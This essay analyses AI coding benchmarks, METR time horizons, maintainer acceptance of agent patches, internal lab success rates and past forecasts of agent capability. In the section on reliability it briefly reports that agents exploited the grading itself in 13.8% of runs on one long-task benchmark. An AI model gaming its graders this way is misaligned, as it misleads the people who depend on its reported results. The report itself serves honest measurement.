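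The 80% horizon is a stricter test because METR can measure it with shorter tasks. The calculation from task lengths put that horizon at 11 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives METR's figure as about four hours. A rough estimate based on the model's gain on SWE-bench Pro was much closer, at 2.5 to 4 hours.

### Predictions from several benchmarks

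Before METR measured Claude Opus 4.6, one forecaster estimated its horizon from several benchmarks. The forecaster added results from SWE-bench Pro, Terminal-Bench and two other benchmarks to Epoch's data, refitted the index, and related it to the horizons of eight models that METR had already measured. This method gave Claude Opus 4.6 a very long horizon, largely because of one high score on ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of abstract puzzles. The forecaster did not believe the result and guessed 8.7 hours instead. A poll of the forecaster's followers averaged 7.9 hours.

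METR's estimate was 12 hours, so both guesses were too low, though well inside METR's interval. The calculation was also unstable. Google published scores for Gemini 3.1 Pro soon afterwards, and refitting the index lowered the estimated difficulty of ARC-AGI-2 and raised that of SWE-bench Pro. GPT-5.3-Codex then moved ahead of Claude Opus 4.6, although neither model's scores had changed.

Naam describes a simpler rule of thumb, with one doubling of the 80% horizon for about every five ECI points. At the recent pace of 14 points a year, the horizon would double every 4.3 months. This matches METR's figure of 131 days almost exactly, but the match isn't independent confirmation because the rule comes from the same models that METR measured.

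Claude Mythos Preview provides a better test of the rule. The 80% horizon rose from 27 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 to about four hours for Mythos Preview, slightly more than three doublings. Under the rule, that increase should take about 16 index points. Claude Fable 5, which came out after Mythos Preview, is only 12.5 points above Opus 4.5 (162.5 versus 150.0). If Mythos Preview was no more capable than Fable 5, the rule would have predicted a horizon of at most two and a half hours. METR revised its tasks between the two measurements, which may explain some of the gap between the predicted and measured horizons.

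We can use the rule to judge whether a model's horizon is likely to be nearer one hour or ten, but not to date a milestone that depends on a horizon of, say, eight hours. If the estimated horizon is off by a factor of two, the date shifts by one doubling time.

### Too few long tasks

To find the 50% point reliably, METR needs many tasks that a model fails and many that it solves, but by 2026 the best models were solving some of the hardest tasks in the set. Lee (2026) notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was twice that for GPT-5.2, released two months earlier. But its interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, so the difference might have been due to chance. David Rein of METR said, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

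The problem was worse for Claude Mythos Preview. Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* reports that the model completed some tasks that take people about 16 hours. Only 5 of METR's 228 tasks were at least that long, so the interval for the model's horizon ran from 8.5 to 55 hours. When METR added the model to its chart in May 2026, it also warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks.

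Even the lengths of the long tasks are uncertain. In its January 2026 revision, METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and used estimates for the other 26. If those estimates are too high, so are the horizons of the best models. The horizons of older models would barely be affected, because they depend mostly on shorter tasks. The doubling time would then look shorter than it is, for the same reason as on SWE-bench Verified.

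Critics had already pointed to a shortage of tasks. According to *How to game the METR plot*, the horizons of the best models in 2025 lay between one and four hours, a range that contained only 14 tasks. If an estimate depended on those tasks alone, solving one more of them would raise the success rate by seven percentage points. With a slope of 0.6, this would lengthen the horizon by almost 40%. METR fits its curve to all the tasks, which reduces the effect of any one of them, but the tasks near a model's horizon still affect the estimate a lot.

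With so little data at the top, the details of the analysis also matter more. In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in regularisation, which penalises extreme shapes in the fitted curves. The correction shortened the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had less effect on older ones.

Kwa and colleagues are more confident in the trend than in any single model's horizon, because all the models do the same tasks. If the set contains unusually easy tasks, every model's horizon comes out too long, but the growth from one model to the next is still roughly right. This argument is reasonable for models in the middle of the range, but weaker when the newest model fails almost none of the tasks, because the errors then affect that model far more than the others.

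### Tasks ten times as long are not always equally harder

METR's formula assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this on METR's 228 tasks. They related difficulty to human time with a flexible curve that could never slope downwards, instead of a straight line. They also estimated a separate difficulty for each task from the models' successes and failures.

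They found that difficulty hardly rises as task length increases from 2 to 30 minutes. Outside this range, it rises almost steadily with the logarithm of task length. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and take up the same height on METR's chart.

To check that the curve was not just a closer fit to noise, they divided the tasks into five groups, fitted the curve to four and predicted the results in the fifth. Their two versions beat the straight-line method on all 12 measures of accuracy. Most of the improvement came from models with horizons of between 2 and 15 minutes, roughly those of the GPT-4 era. For the strongest models, the different methods gave nearly the same curves.

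This criticism only partly undermines METR's trend. When Nguyen and Fithian plotted each model's estimated ability without converting it into time, and stretched the scale to fit, the result was almost identical to METR's published horizons. They suggest that the straight-line method may have been measuring ability all along, and that its units of time are misleading in the 2-to-30-minute range. Forecasters can therefore still use the chart to see how quickly models improved. Predicting when agents will be able to do month-long projects is harder, because that depends on the units of time. Nobody knows whether difficulty keeps rising steadily with task length beyond the tasks METR has tested, and another flat or steep stretch could bring the date much closer or push it back.

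Lewis (2026) goes further in *General capability*, arguing that no existing scale measures AI capability in equal steps, so even the claim that progress is exponential depends on the choice of scale. This is a strong objection to claims about how much "better" one model is than another. It matters less for predicting when AI will reach a milestone, because a forecaster only needs to know which level on the scale corresponds to the milestone and when models will reach it.

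The time a task takes people is also a better guide to its difficulty in some fields than in others. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to areas such as self-driving and computer use, and found exponential growth there too, but at very different levels. Nguyen and Fithian note that on video-understanding tasks, METR found only a weak link between how long people took and whether models succeeded.

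### Witkin's criticism and METR's position

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that the chart is close to worthless as evidence about AI's effect on real jobs, partly because METR's tasks are unrealistic. Software grades all of them, none involves working with others, and few penalize a single mistake. Kwa and colleagues rated the tasks of at least a minute for "messiness", meaning how closely they resembled real work in such respects, and no model in the original study succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half. Witkin thinks this should have been the main result.

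Kwa and colleagues agree that models do worse on messy tasks, even after allowing for task length. But success on these tasks rose at a similar rate, with no sign of a plateau. That reply is convincing about the trend, but it does not settle how long a task an agent can complete in an ordinary workplace, because even METR's messier tasks are graded automatically.

Witkin also suspects that models had seen some of the answers. Most of METR's tasks longer than a minute come from a collection called HCAST. Of the 35 groups of HCAST tasks that Witkin could identify in METR's set, 11 had public solutions, and another 10 had public tasks but no public solutions. Contamination was therefore possible, but these counts don't show how much it raised the horizons.

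Witkin's most serious complaint is about the people METR timed. METR recruited them mainly through its own staff's contacts, and each task had only about three successful attempts on average. METR also paid by the hour, which rewards slow work, but the contractors earned bonuses for succeeding and for being faster than everyone else. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports that METR describes this scheme as pushing the times towards the shortest a person would need. Without an experiment on pay, nobody can tell whether the hourly rate slowed the contractors more than the bonuses sped them up.

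An error that changes all the times by the same proportion would not change the doubling time. If every task really takes half as long as METR thinks, for example, every horizon halves. Witkin's complaint therefore weakens claims such as "this model can do 12-hour tasks" much more than it weakens METR's estimates of growth.

METR makes fairly modest claims. In January 2026 Thomas Kwa, one of the paper's lead researchers, wrote for METR that many readers overstate the precision of the horizons and draw conclusions the evidence does not fully support, though he stood by the core results. METR also says on the chart's page that an eight-hour horizon would not mean AI can do a professional's daily work. The people it times are new to the code, like a freelancer or a new employee, so they need longer than someone who works on it every day.

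This difference can be very large. In a small set of real repairs to METR's own software, Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers. If the same ratio held elsewhere, Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon would correspond to between 40 minutes and about two and a half hours of an experienced maintainer's time. Results from inside companies also suggest shorter horizons than METR's chart does. For example, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports a 46% success rate for October on research tasks of two to four hours.

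## From passing tests to work that is accepted

A benchmark's tests check only how the changed program behaves. A maintainer, the person who looks after a project's code, also has to read the change and work with it afterwards. Suppose an agent fixes a bug in how a program reads dates by copying a forty-line function and changing one line of the copy. Every test passes, but anyone who later changes how the program handles dates must find and edit both functions, so a careful maintainer would send the patch back.

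Patches can also ignore a project's conventions, change more code than necessary, or break a feature that no test covers. In *Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice*, Shayanfar, Gallaba and Hassan (2026) note that "resolved" means only that a patch passed the benchmark's own tests, and cite research in which such patches failed developers' wider tests. They ran six agents on 2,487 tasks from five benchmarks. Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 1,083 of the tasks, and its patches tended to be larger than human patches on one benchmark of new features and smaller on another.

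The six agents also did better on changes confined to a small part of the codebase, and on simpler code with fewer connections to the rest of the program. An average score therefore probably overstates how well an agent will do on the core of a program, where mistakes cause the most damage.

### What maintainers accept

In March 2026 METR measured how many passing patches maintainers would accept. It recruited four active maintainers from three SWE-bench Verified projects: two from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, one from Sphinx and one from pytest, a testing tool. They reviewed 296 patches that agents had written for 95 of the benchmark's tasks. Of these patches, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests and 31 had failed. The agents used five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the oldest, to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the newest.

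The maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub, as they would any contribution, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. They accepted each patch or asked for changes, and gave their main reason. METR told them to overlook missing tests, which made the reviews more lenient than usual.

Reviewers are not perfectly consistent, so METR also had the maintainers review 47 human-written patches from the same benchmark as a baseline. The projects had already merged all 47, but the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted gets an adjusted rate of 50%.

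On average, the five models passed the tests on about 56% of the tasks. The maintainers would have merged patches for about 21%, which the adjustment raises to about 31%. METR puts the gap between the test pass rate and the adjusted merge rate at 24.2 points, with a standard error of 2.7, so chance can't explain it. Even after the adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

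The adjustment is debatable because it assumes that a maintainer who rejects a third of good human patches would also reject a third of equally good AI patches. Without the adjustment, the gap is 35 points. But the maintainers may have recognised some of the human patches, which their projects had merged years before. That would have inflated the 68% acceptance rate and made the adjusted gap too wide.

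The study counted every patch that failed the tests as one that maintainers would reject. It included the 31 failing patches to check this assumption. They covered 27 tasks, and the tests had rejected a valid patch on only one of them.

Some patches failed review because the code was verbose or ignored the project's standards. Others broke other code or did not fix the reported problem. The mix of these failures changed from model to model, which the scores did not show. Claude Opus 4 passed the tests on nine more tasks than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a gain of about nine points, but maintainers accepted hardly any more of its work because most of the additional passing patches were badly written. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then passed on only three more tasks than Opus 4, and its main improvement was in code quality. A forecaster watching only the score would have thought the improvement from 3.7 Sonnet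 to Opus 4 much more important than the one from Opus 4 to Sonnet 4.5.

### Is the gap growing?

Acceptance rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the automatic score. If that difference is real and lasts, each further point of score will add less than one point of acceptance. But the evidence is weak. The standard error is 5.5 points, so a 95% interval runs from about −1 to 20. When METR counted only models that led the field on release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, which is no evidence of a difference. On scikit-learn's tasks, acceptance even appeared to rise faster than the score.

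The size of the gap is better established, and it can be expressed as a delay. The share of tasks on which models passed the tests rose from 32% to 66% in the fifteen months between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4.5, or about 28 points a year. At that rate, the 24-point gap equals about ten months of progress. If acceptance really does rise 9.6 points a year more slowly, it would take about sixteen months to reach today's test score. These delays are rough and apply only to scores in the middle of the range, because a score cannot stay 24 points ahead of acceptance once acceptance passes 76%.

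### Feedback and second attempts

The study's most important limit is that every agent had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor whose patch is sent back can read the comments and revise it. METR says its result does not show that agents are incapable of passing review, and it expects better prompting to remove many of the faults. The study also used only one scaffold and covered small repairs, for which the human patches changed about 17 lines on average. The newest model tested dates from September 2025.

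Some evidence suggests that feedback helps a lot. Bhati describes a Microsoft Research study in which 19 developers worked with an agent on 33 real issues. They resolved about half, and developers who worked with the agent step by step did better than those who asked for the whole solution at once. In LinearB's data from ordinary company work, programmers at the best-performing organisations merged agents' pull requests 86% as often as people's, compared with about 55% in METR's maintainer study. This comparison does not isolate the effect of feedback, because many of the agents in LinearB's data used later models and programmers could fix or drop bad work before submitting it.

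Neither study recorded the time those corrections take. An agent whose work needs three rounds of comments may match a good colleague's acceptance rate without saving its user any time.

### Trials of developers' speed

METR's randomised trial in early 2025 did capture that extra work, because it timed tasks from end to end. The experienced developers in the trial were 19% slower with AI, so a one-hour job took about 71 minutes. The result surprised METR and other experts, partly because the best models of the time could solve 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified without help. METR now thinks the gap between passing tests and being accepted makes the slowdown slightly less surprising. The trial is a poor guide to current tools, because it predates almost all the agents that programmers now use. It still shows that people can misjudge whether AI makes them faster or slower, since the developers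 had expected to be faster.

Later studies record what programmers did with agents' output, though none is a randomised trial. Bhati reports on SWE-chat, a Stanford collection of 6,000 real sessions with coding agents. Only 44% of the code that agents produced survived into the saved version of the project, and users corrected, interrupted or otherwise objected to the agent in 44% of turns. But results varied so much between sessions that a single average describes few of them. In 41% of sessions, the agent wrote practically all of the code that users kept, and in 23% it wrote none.

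Demirer, Musolff and Yang estimate that autonomous agents increase recorded code changes by 180%, but projects by only 50% and releases by 30%. Bhati thinks review, integration and testing have become the bottleneck. The figures fit that explanation, although programmers who can produce code easily may also save smaller changes more often. In Google's 2025 survey of nearly 5,000 technology professionals, greater use of AI was associated with faster delivery and less stable software, but a survey can't establish that AI caused either.

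Evidence from AI companies is more favourable and more recent. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that OpenAI offered 28 researchers a hypothetical choice between its newest internal model and a mid-career human engineer with a model from 2024. All but one preferred the new model. This is good evidence that its researchers find agents valuable, but much weaker evidence of how much time agents save, since METR's developers also believed AI was helping them.

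### Success rates inside OpenAI and Google

OpenAI has published two sets of figures on how often AI agents succeed at tasks its own researchers give them. For the first set, in September 2026, OpenAI used an AI agent to classify the outcomes and grouped the tasks by how long they would take a person. Success rates generally rose between January and July at several task lengths, but more than half of the successes on four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. The figures also exclude tasks with unclear outcomes.

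The second set, from 18 November, counts tasks that agents completed on their own. According to OpenAI, the estimated success rate rose between March and October from 23% to 46% on two- to four-hour tasks, and from 13% to 35% on four- to eight-hour tasks. The rate depends heavily on the kind of work. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) gives two of the figures in this table, and the others come from OpenAI's summary.

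| Task at OpenAI | Completed without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring the training of a model | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching a training run | 35% |
| Building environments to train and evaluate models | 29% |
| Writing code for the systems that run finished models | 25% |

The last two rows are closest to what coding benchmarks test, and they have the lowest rates. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, solves 96.9% of the repaired SWE-bench Pro. OpenAI's broader categories follow the same order: 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure between August and October, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*.

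As OpenAI itself warns, the rise in the success rate since March may partly reflect a change in what researchers ask for. It is hard to guess whether this change makes the improvement look larger or smaller than it is. If researchers learn what agents are bad at and stop asking for it, the success rate will rise even if the model hasn't improved. But if they come to trust agents and give them harder work, the rate will understate the improvement.

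OpenAI also announced in its September post that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This is compatible with a 35% success rate on tasks of less than a day, because the definition allows for human direction and sets no minimum success rate. A forecaster who had used the intern as a milestone would have to record it as reached, but would learn little from that about whether work can be delegated without supervision.

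Google has published less. The contents of the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) list two findings on AI research at the company: agents are automating some components while people remain involved, and the end-to-end process has not sped up significantly. Google also released a chart of success by task length, but it covers only one period.

### Sixteen minutes or a working week

Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, compares these company figures with METR's time horizons. Naam estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and sixteen minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faulty tools. Converting Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) scores into METR's 80% horizon gives estimates 41 times as long as Google's figure and 33 times as long as OpenAI's. Naam concludes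 that the benchmark-based charts are badly misleading about real work, and that the gap is widening.

OpenAI's published rates allow a rough check. If each rate is assigned to the geometric midpoint of its range of task lengths, the October rates apply to tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours. A logistic curve through those two points crosses 50% at about 2.2 hours and 80% at about 16 minutes. The same calculation for March gives 51 minutes for 50% and 13 minutes for 80%.

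| | 50% success | 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 51 minutes | 13 minutes |
| October 2026 | 2.2 hours | 16 minutes |

On this reading, the length of task at which agents succeed half the time grew 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling about every five months. That is not much slower than METR's recent trend. The length at which they succeed 80% of the time hardly changed, which supports Naam's claim that reliable work is falling behind the forecasts. But the 80% values lie far outside the data, and small errors change them a lot. If the October success rate on the longer tasks had been 33% instead of 35%, the curve would cross 80% at 24 minutes.

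The best reply to Naam is that METR's and OpenAI's hours may measure different people's time. METR times skilled people who are new to the code. Naam acknowledges that an expert in the field can be up to ten times as fast, but argues that this can't explain gaps of 33 and 41 times, since a factor of ten would still leave a gap of three or four times. The factor can exceed ten, however. In METR's small set of repairs to its own software, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers. If OpenAI's estimates refer to its own researchers, who know their code well, a factor of 18 would shrink the 33-fold gap to less than twofold.

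The comparison also changes if METR's measurements replace the extrapolations from the index. METR measured a 50% horizon of about 16 hours and an 80% horizon of about four hours for Claude Mythos Preview. These are roughly 7 and 15 times the October values for OpenAI in the table, within the range that familiarity with the code could explain. GPT-6 Astra is newer and reportedly manages tasks of about a working week. If that means 40 hours, it is 18 times OpenAI's 50% value, at the top of the range. The difference in how the tasks were timed could therefore account for most of the gap, but only if METR's handful of repairs is typical and OpenAI's estimates are of an expert's time. OpenAI's September post says only that they are the time "a human" would take.

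The tasks also differ. Lee notes that benchmark tasks are well defined, self-contained and easy to check, while work in a company depends on other work and other people, and its goals may change partway through. This is a reason to expect lower rates in practice, even if the benchmark figures are accurate and the hours are counted the same way. Naam is right that a forecast about real research should start from data on real research where they exist.

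Another difference is whether successes achieved with help count. In OpenAI's September data, more than half of the successes on long tasks involved an intervention, so counting only unaided successes cuts the success rate on those tasks by more than half. The unaided rate is the right one for judging whether agents can work alone, but it is too strict for judging how useful they are to a researcher who is available to answer questions.

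AI can also speed up research a lot even if it rarely succeeds without help. METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI, which thezvi finds unsurprising. A researcher can start several agents, keep the results that work and discard the rest. By mid-October, more than two thirds of OpenAI's researchers were running at least four agents at once. The pace of research is then limited by how quickly they can tell good results from bad.

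### The cost of checking

Whether delegation saves time depends on the cost of a review as well as on the success rate. Take a task that a programmer could do in two hours. Explaining it to an agent takes 10 minutes and reviewing the result takes 20. If the result is bad, the programmer discards it and does the task by hand. With a success rate of p, the expected time in minutes is

10 + 20 + (1 − p) × 120

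At 80% success this comes to 54 minutes, less than half of the original two hours. Delegation breaks even at a 25% success rate, where the programmer spends 30 minutes on every task to save two hours on one in four. Agents that failed most of the time could therefore already be worth using, provided that somebody checked the results.

Short tasks are less favourable. If the programmer could do a task in half an hour, the same 30 minutes of explaining and reviewing would use up the entire saving, even with an agent that never failed. Reviews can also take much longer than 20 minutes. At Google, according to a figure Bhati cites, a developer spends about 60 minutes of active work on a change between sending it for review and submitting it. If a two-hour task needed 60 minutes of checking and correction instead of 20, the break-even success rate would rise from 25% to 58%.

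Reviewing also limits how much a better model can help. Even with a perfect agent, the two-hour task would still take 30 minutes of the programmer's time, so the programmer could do at most four times as much work. In this example, raising the success rate from 80% to 95% saves 18 minutes a task, and raising it further to 99% saves less than five more. To go beyond a fourfold gain, the programmer has to review faster or stop reviewing.

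### Why 80% is not enough without review

Without a review, the programmer saves 20 minutes on each task, but mistakes go into the product. Let C be the total cost of one such mistake in minutes, including the time to find it and put it right. The expected cost is then 10 + (1 − p) × C, and skipping the review pays only if

(1 − p) × (C − 120) < 20

| Success rate | Time per task with review | Skipping review pays if a mistake costs less than |
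|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90 minutes | 2.7 hours |
| 80% | 54 minutes | 3.7 hours |
| 95% | 36 minutes | 8.7 hours |
| 99% | 31 minutes | 35 hours |

An agent that succeeds 80% of the time can safely work unchecked on a script that someone will use only once, because a mistake there does little harm. A fault in a billing system could easily take a team a 40-hour week to trace and repair, so the agent would need a success rate of just over 99% to work on one unchecked. If a mistake could leak a customer database, the rate would have to be much closer to 100%.

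In the table, reviewers catch every mistake, but real reviewers miss some. Supervised work is therefore less safe than the table suggests, and the case for paying for reviews is weaker. TechRadar reports that work by OpenAI's agents can look finished but contain mistakes that take substantial human effort to correct. Such work takes the most effort to review because a quick look won't reveal the mistakes.

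Errors matter even more when tasks build on each other. Suppose a new feature takes ten tasks, each relying on the one before. If an agent has an 80% chance of succeeding at each task and nobody checks its work, the chance that all ten are right is 11% (0.8^10). It would need a 99% success rate on each task to have a 90% chance of getting the whole feature right. But if a programmer checks each task before the next one starts and redoes the failures, the feature will be finished, with two tasks redone on average.

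This calculation assumes that failures are independent. In practice they tend to cluster in projects that are difficult throughout, so the chance of a perfect run is higher than 11%. An agent may also notice and repair an earlier mistake. Neither effect makes an 80% success rate nearly high enough for unchecked work.

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus makes a similar complaint about METR's chart. Its main line shows 50% success, which Marcus calls a low bar, and there are no data for 95% or 99%. The complaint is fair for unsupervised delegation, but weaker against using the chart to forecast supervised delegation, since a 50% success rate is already twice the break-even rate in the two-hour example.

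### Reliability apart from the average

Two agents with the same average score can differ greatly in reliability. One might solve only the same half of the tasks every time, while the other solves every task in half of its attempts. The first is much easier to work with, because its users can learn which tasks to do themselves.

On METR's tasks, agents mostly get consistent results when they repeat a task. Results on Pigott's larger tasks were more erratic. Claude Opus 5.5 earned full marks at least once on 47 tasks, but did so on every attempt for only nine of them. Seeing it solve one of the 47 would have given someone little reason to rely on it the next time. Pigott's tasks are harder and the grading is stricter, so the two results don't show that newer agents are less consistent than older ones.

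Consistency helps only if people can tell in advance which tasks an agent will succeed at, and the three researchers at Answer.AI who tried Devin for a month could not. OpenAI's breakdown by type of work is more encouraging, because a team that knows agents succeed at 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of one kind of coding can at least decide where to spend its reviewing time.

Automatic checks are another way to raise reliability without a better model. Suppose an agent succeeds 80% of the time, and a program catches nine out of ten failures without rejecting any good work. Of every 100 results, 82 get through and 2 of those are wrong, so nearly 98% of the accepted work is correct. A team with such checks could move to unsupervised delegation earlier than its agent's success rate would suggest.

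Good checks are hard to make, though. Bhati describes a system at Meta in which a language model writes tests and a filter removes the unhelpful ones. In one evaluation, 75% of the tests could be built, 57% passed reliably and 25% covered code that no earlier test had. In wider use, Meta's engineers accepted 73% of the tests the filter recommended.

Agents' own tests are a weaker safeguard. Bhati also cites a 2026 study by Chen and colleagues, in which agents working on SWE-bench wrote tests about as often on the tasks they failed as on those they solved. Telling them to write more or fewer tests made no significant difference to the outcome. Many of the tests only printed what the program was doing and would not have caught a fault later. Agents can also exploit the grading itself. Researchers saw this in 13.8% of runs on SWE-Marathon, a benchmark of very long tasks on which no agent scored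 above 30%.

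## Forecasts and thresholds set in advance, and how they turned out

Forecasts that people wrote down in advance are a fairer test than comparisons of scores with practical advances made afterwards, because hindsight can find patterns that nobody could have used at the time. To forecast a milestone from a benchmark score, people have to predict both how fast the score will rise and what AI will be able to do in practice once it has risen. Most recorded forecasts cover only the score.

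### The AI Digest survey

In December 2024, AI Digest, a publication about AI progress, began asking people to predict where AI would stand at the end of 2025. Epoch AI analysed the answers of 421 forecasters. Of these, 73% had some professional or academic experience in AI, though four-fifths of that group had five years or less. Half of the forecasters thought that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

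Five questions were about benchmarks. METR's RE-Bench consists of open-ended machine-learning problems, on which the starting code scores 0 and a human expert's result scores 1. Cybench uses tasks from professional hacking competitions. OSWorld tests simple computer tasks, such as adding page numbers to a document, and FrontierMath consists of very hard mathematics problems.

| Benchmark | Best score when the survey opened | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Actual score |
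|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 55.0% (71.7% after o3) | 88% | 80.9% |
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2.0% (24% after o3) | 40% | 40.7% |

SWE-bench Verified was the only benchmark on which the median forecast was too high. The forecasters expected a gain of 16 points over o3's score, and the actual gain was nine. In log-odds, the gain was 0.51, a little under half the expected 1.06.

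The forecasters who explained their answers gave three main reasons for expecting a high score: reasoning models suited this kind of task, AI companies were working hard to raise this particular score, and scores usually climb quickly once they reach the steep part of the S-curve. Epoch AI agreed with all three and was slightly puzzled that the score did not come closer to 90%. It doubted that faulty tasks had capped scores at about 80%, because other analyses put the share of faulty tasks at 5% to 10% and the models it had tested had between them solved 87% of the tasks.

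Epoch AI was right about the cap. Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9% in April 2026, a little over three months after the survey's deadline. The three arguments explain why the score would rise but give little basis for predicting the month, and scores on this benchmark rose in jumps. A forecast for a fixed date can therefore be seven points too high even if the forecaster understood the trend.

Some participants also gave a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. For SWE-bench Verified, 87% of these ranges contained it, so as a group these forecasters had allowed enough room for error. They were overconfident about Cybench, a hacking test, where only 70% of the ranges contained the answer. Many had expected companies not to disclose high scores on that test.

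A single new model could shift the forecasts a lot. The median FrontierMath forecast was about 30% too low among people who answered before OpenAI announced o3, and about 10% too high among those who answered afterwards. The overall median of 40% was almost exactly right, partly because these errors cancelled out.

### Revenue grew faster than the forecasters expected

Survey respondents also predicted the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (their December revenue multiplied by twelve). The median forecast was $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion.

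Part of the error arose because the survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion was out of date; the true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. But many forecasters also expected revenue to only double or triple, which would have brought it to at most $19.2 billion from the corrected figure, whereas it grew 4.8-fold.

Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who came third in the survey, made the same two mistakes. Cotra wrote on Planned Obsolescence that the forecasts were too optimistic for every benchmark except FrontierMath, and that they put revenue at about $17 billion.

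Revenue is a loose measure of practical ability, since it also depends on prices and marketing, and much of it has nothing to do with programming. But coding agents contributed to the growth. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) puts Claude Code's annualized revenue at more than $500 million by September 2025, and *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) puts it at over $2.5 billion by early February 2026. So programmers took up coding agents in large numbers in the year when SWE-bench Verified scores rose less than forecasters expected. Anyone who lowered their forecast of practical use because of the slow rise in scores would have made that forecast less accurate.

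### A statistical forecast

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) calculated their forecasts in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* rather than polling people. They started with Elo ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two models' answers. The best models' ratings had risen in an almost straight line over time, so they extended that line and then fitted a logistic curve to convert ratings into benchmark scores.

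They chose this method after testing six methods on 38 older models. They fitted each method to the earlier models and used it to predict the scores of later ones. The method using Elo ratings had a typical error of 9.5 percentage points, compared with 12.5 for a curve fitted directly to release dates. A method based on a combined benchmark score did slightly better, at 8.2 points, but the researchers could not get all the scores it needed for the newest models.

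The forecast for January 2026 was 87% on SWE-bench Verified, about six points too high. The forecast date for reaching 90% was around March 2026, with a 95% interval from October 2025 to September 2027. The score reached 90% in April. The date forecast was excellent but also lucky, because the leading score rose from about 81% to 94% in a single release. If that model had come out six months later, the same method would have looked much worse.

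The forecast was too low on the other two benchmarks. The researchers predicted 66% on Cybench, but the best score was already 82% at the end of 2025. They predicted 0.73 on RE-Bench and expected models to match the human experts around December 2026, but models did so about a year earlier. The researchers had warned that their method might be too conservative because most of their data predated reasoning models.

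All these figures except the one for RE-Bench assume the best available scaffold. With the researchers' own simple scaffold, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified, while with the best public scaffold it solved 62.2%. Fitting the curve only to results from the simple scaffold delayed the forecast date for reaching 90% by almost two years, from March 2026 to January 2028.

### AI 2027's forecast of 85%

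In April 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of how AI might develop from 2025 to superhuman ability. At the time, they thought 2027 was the single most likely year for artificial general intelligence, though their median dates were later. The scenario's near-term forecasts included a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025.

The best score by then was 74.5%, from Claude Opus 4.1. The leading score did not pass 85% until April 2026, about nine months later than forecast. In its February 2026 review, the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, calls progress on this benchmark surprisingly slow.

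The size of the miss depends on the starting score. The group measures from 72%, roughly the score OpenAI had announced for o3. Critics pointed out that the scenario did not give a starting score, and that the public leaderboard showed only 62.4% to 65% at the time. They noted that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had reached 70.3% when it made several attempts in parallel and a scoring program picked the best one. By mid-2025, Claude Sonnet 4 had scored 80.2% with the same method.

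| Starting score | Score in mid-2025 | Gain needed to reach 85% | Actual gain | Share of the gain achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 72%, as the group counts it | 74.5% | 13 points | 2.5 points | 19% |
| 62.4%, low end of the leaderboard range | 74.5% | 22.6 points | 12.1 points | 54% |
| 70.3%, parallel attempts | 80.2% | 14.7 points | 9.9 points | 67% |

The forecast was too high in every comparison, but measured progress ranged from a fifth to two-thirds of what it implied. The two scores in the last row are comparable because both allow parallel attempts. The first row compares a company's result for an unreleased model with a score from a different company's set-up. A forecast of a gain in score can't be graded properly unless it states the starting score and the set-up.

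The group also graded the scenario as a whole. For each quantity, it calculated the pace of actual progress as a percentage of the predicted pace, so 100% means on schedule. Averages over the different categories ranged from 58% to 66%, and the group settled on roughly 65%. The mean over all 15 predictions is 75%, but seven of them concern computing power, which the group thinks is too much weight for one subject.

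The grade for a single measure could depend on which version of the forecast it was compared with. The length of task that models completed 80% of the time grew 1.04 times as fast as a central projection from the group's own model, but only 0.66 times as fast as the curve the group had published. The two figures differ because the published graph contained an error.

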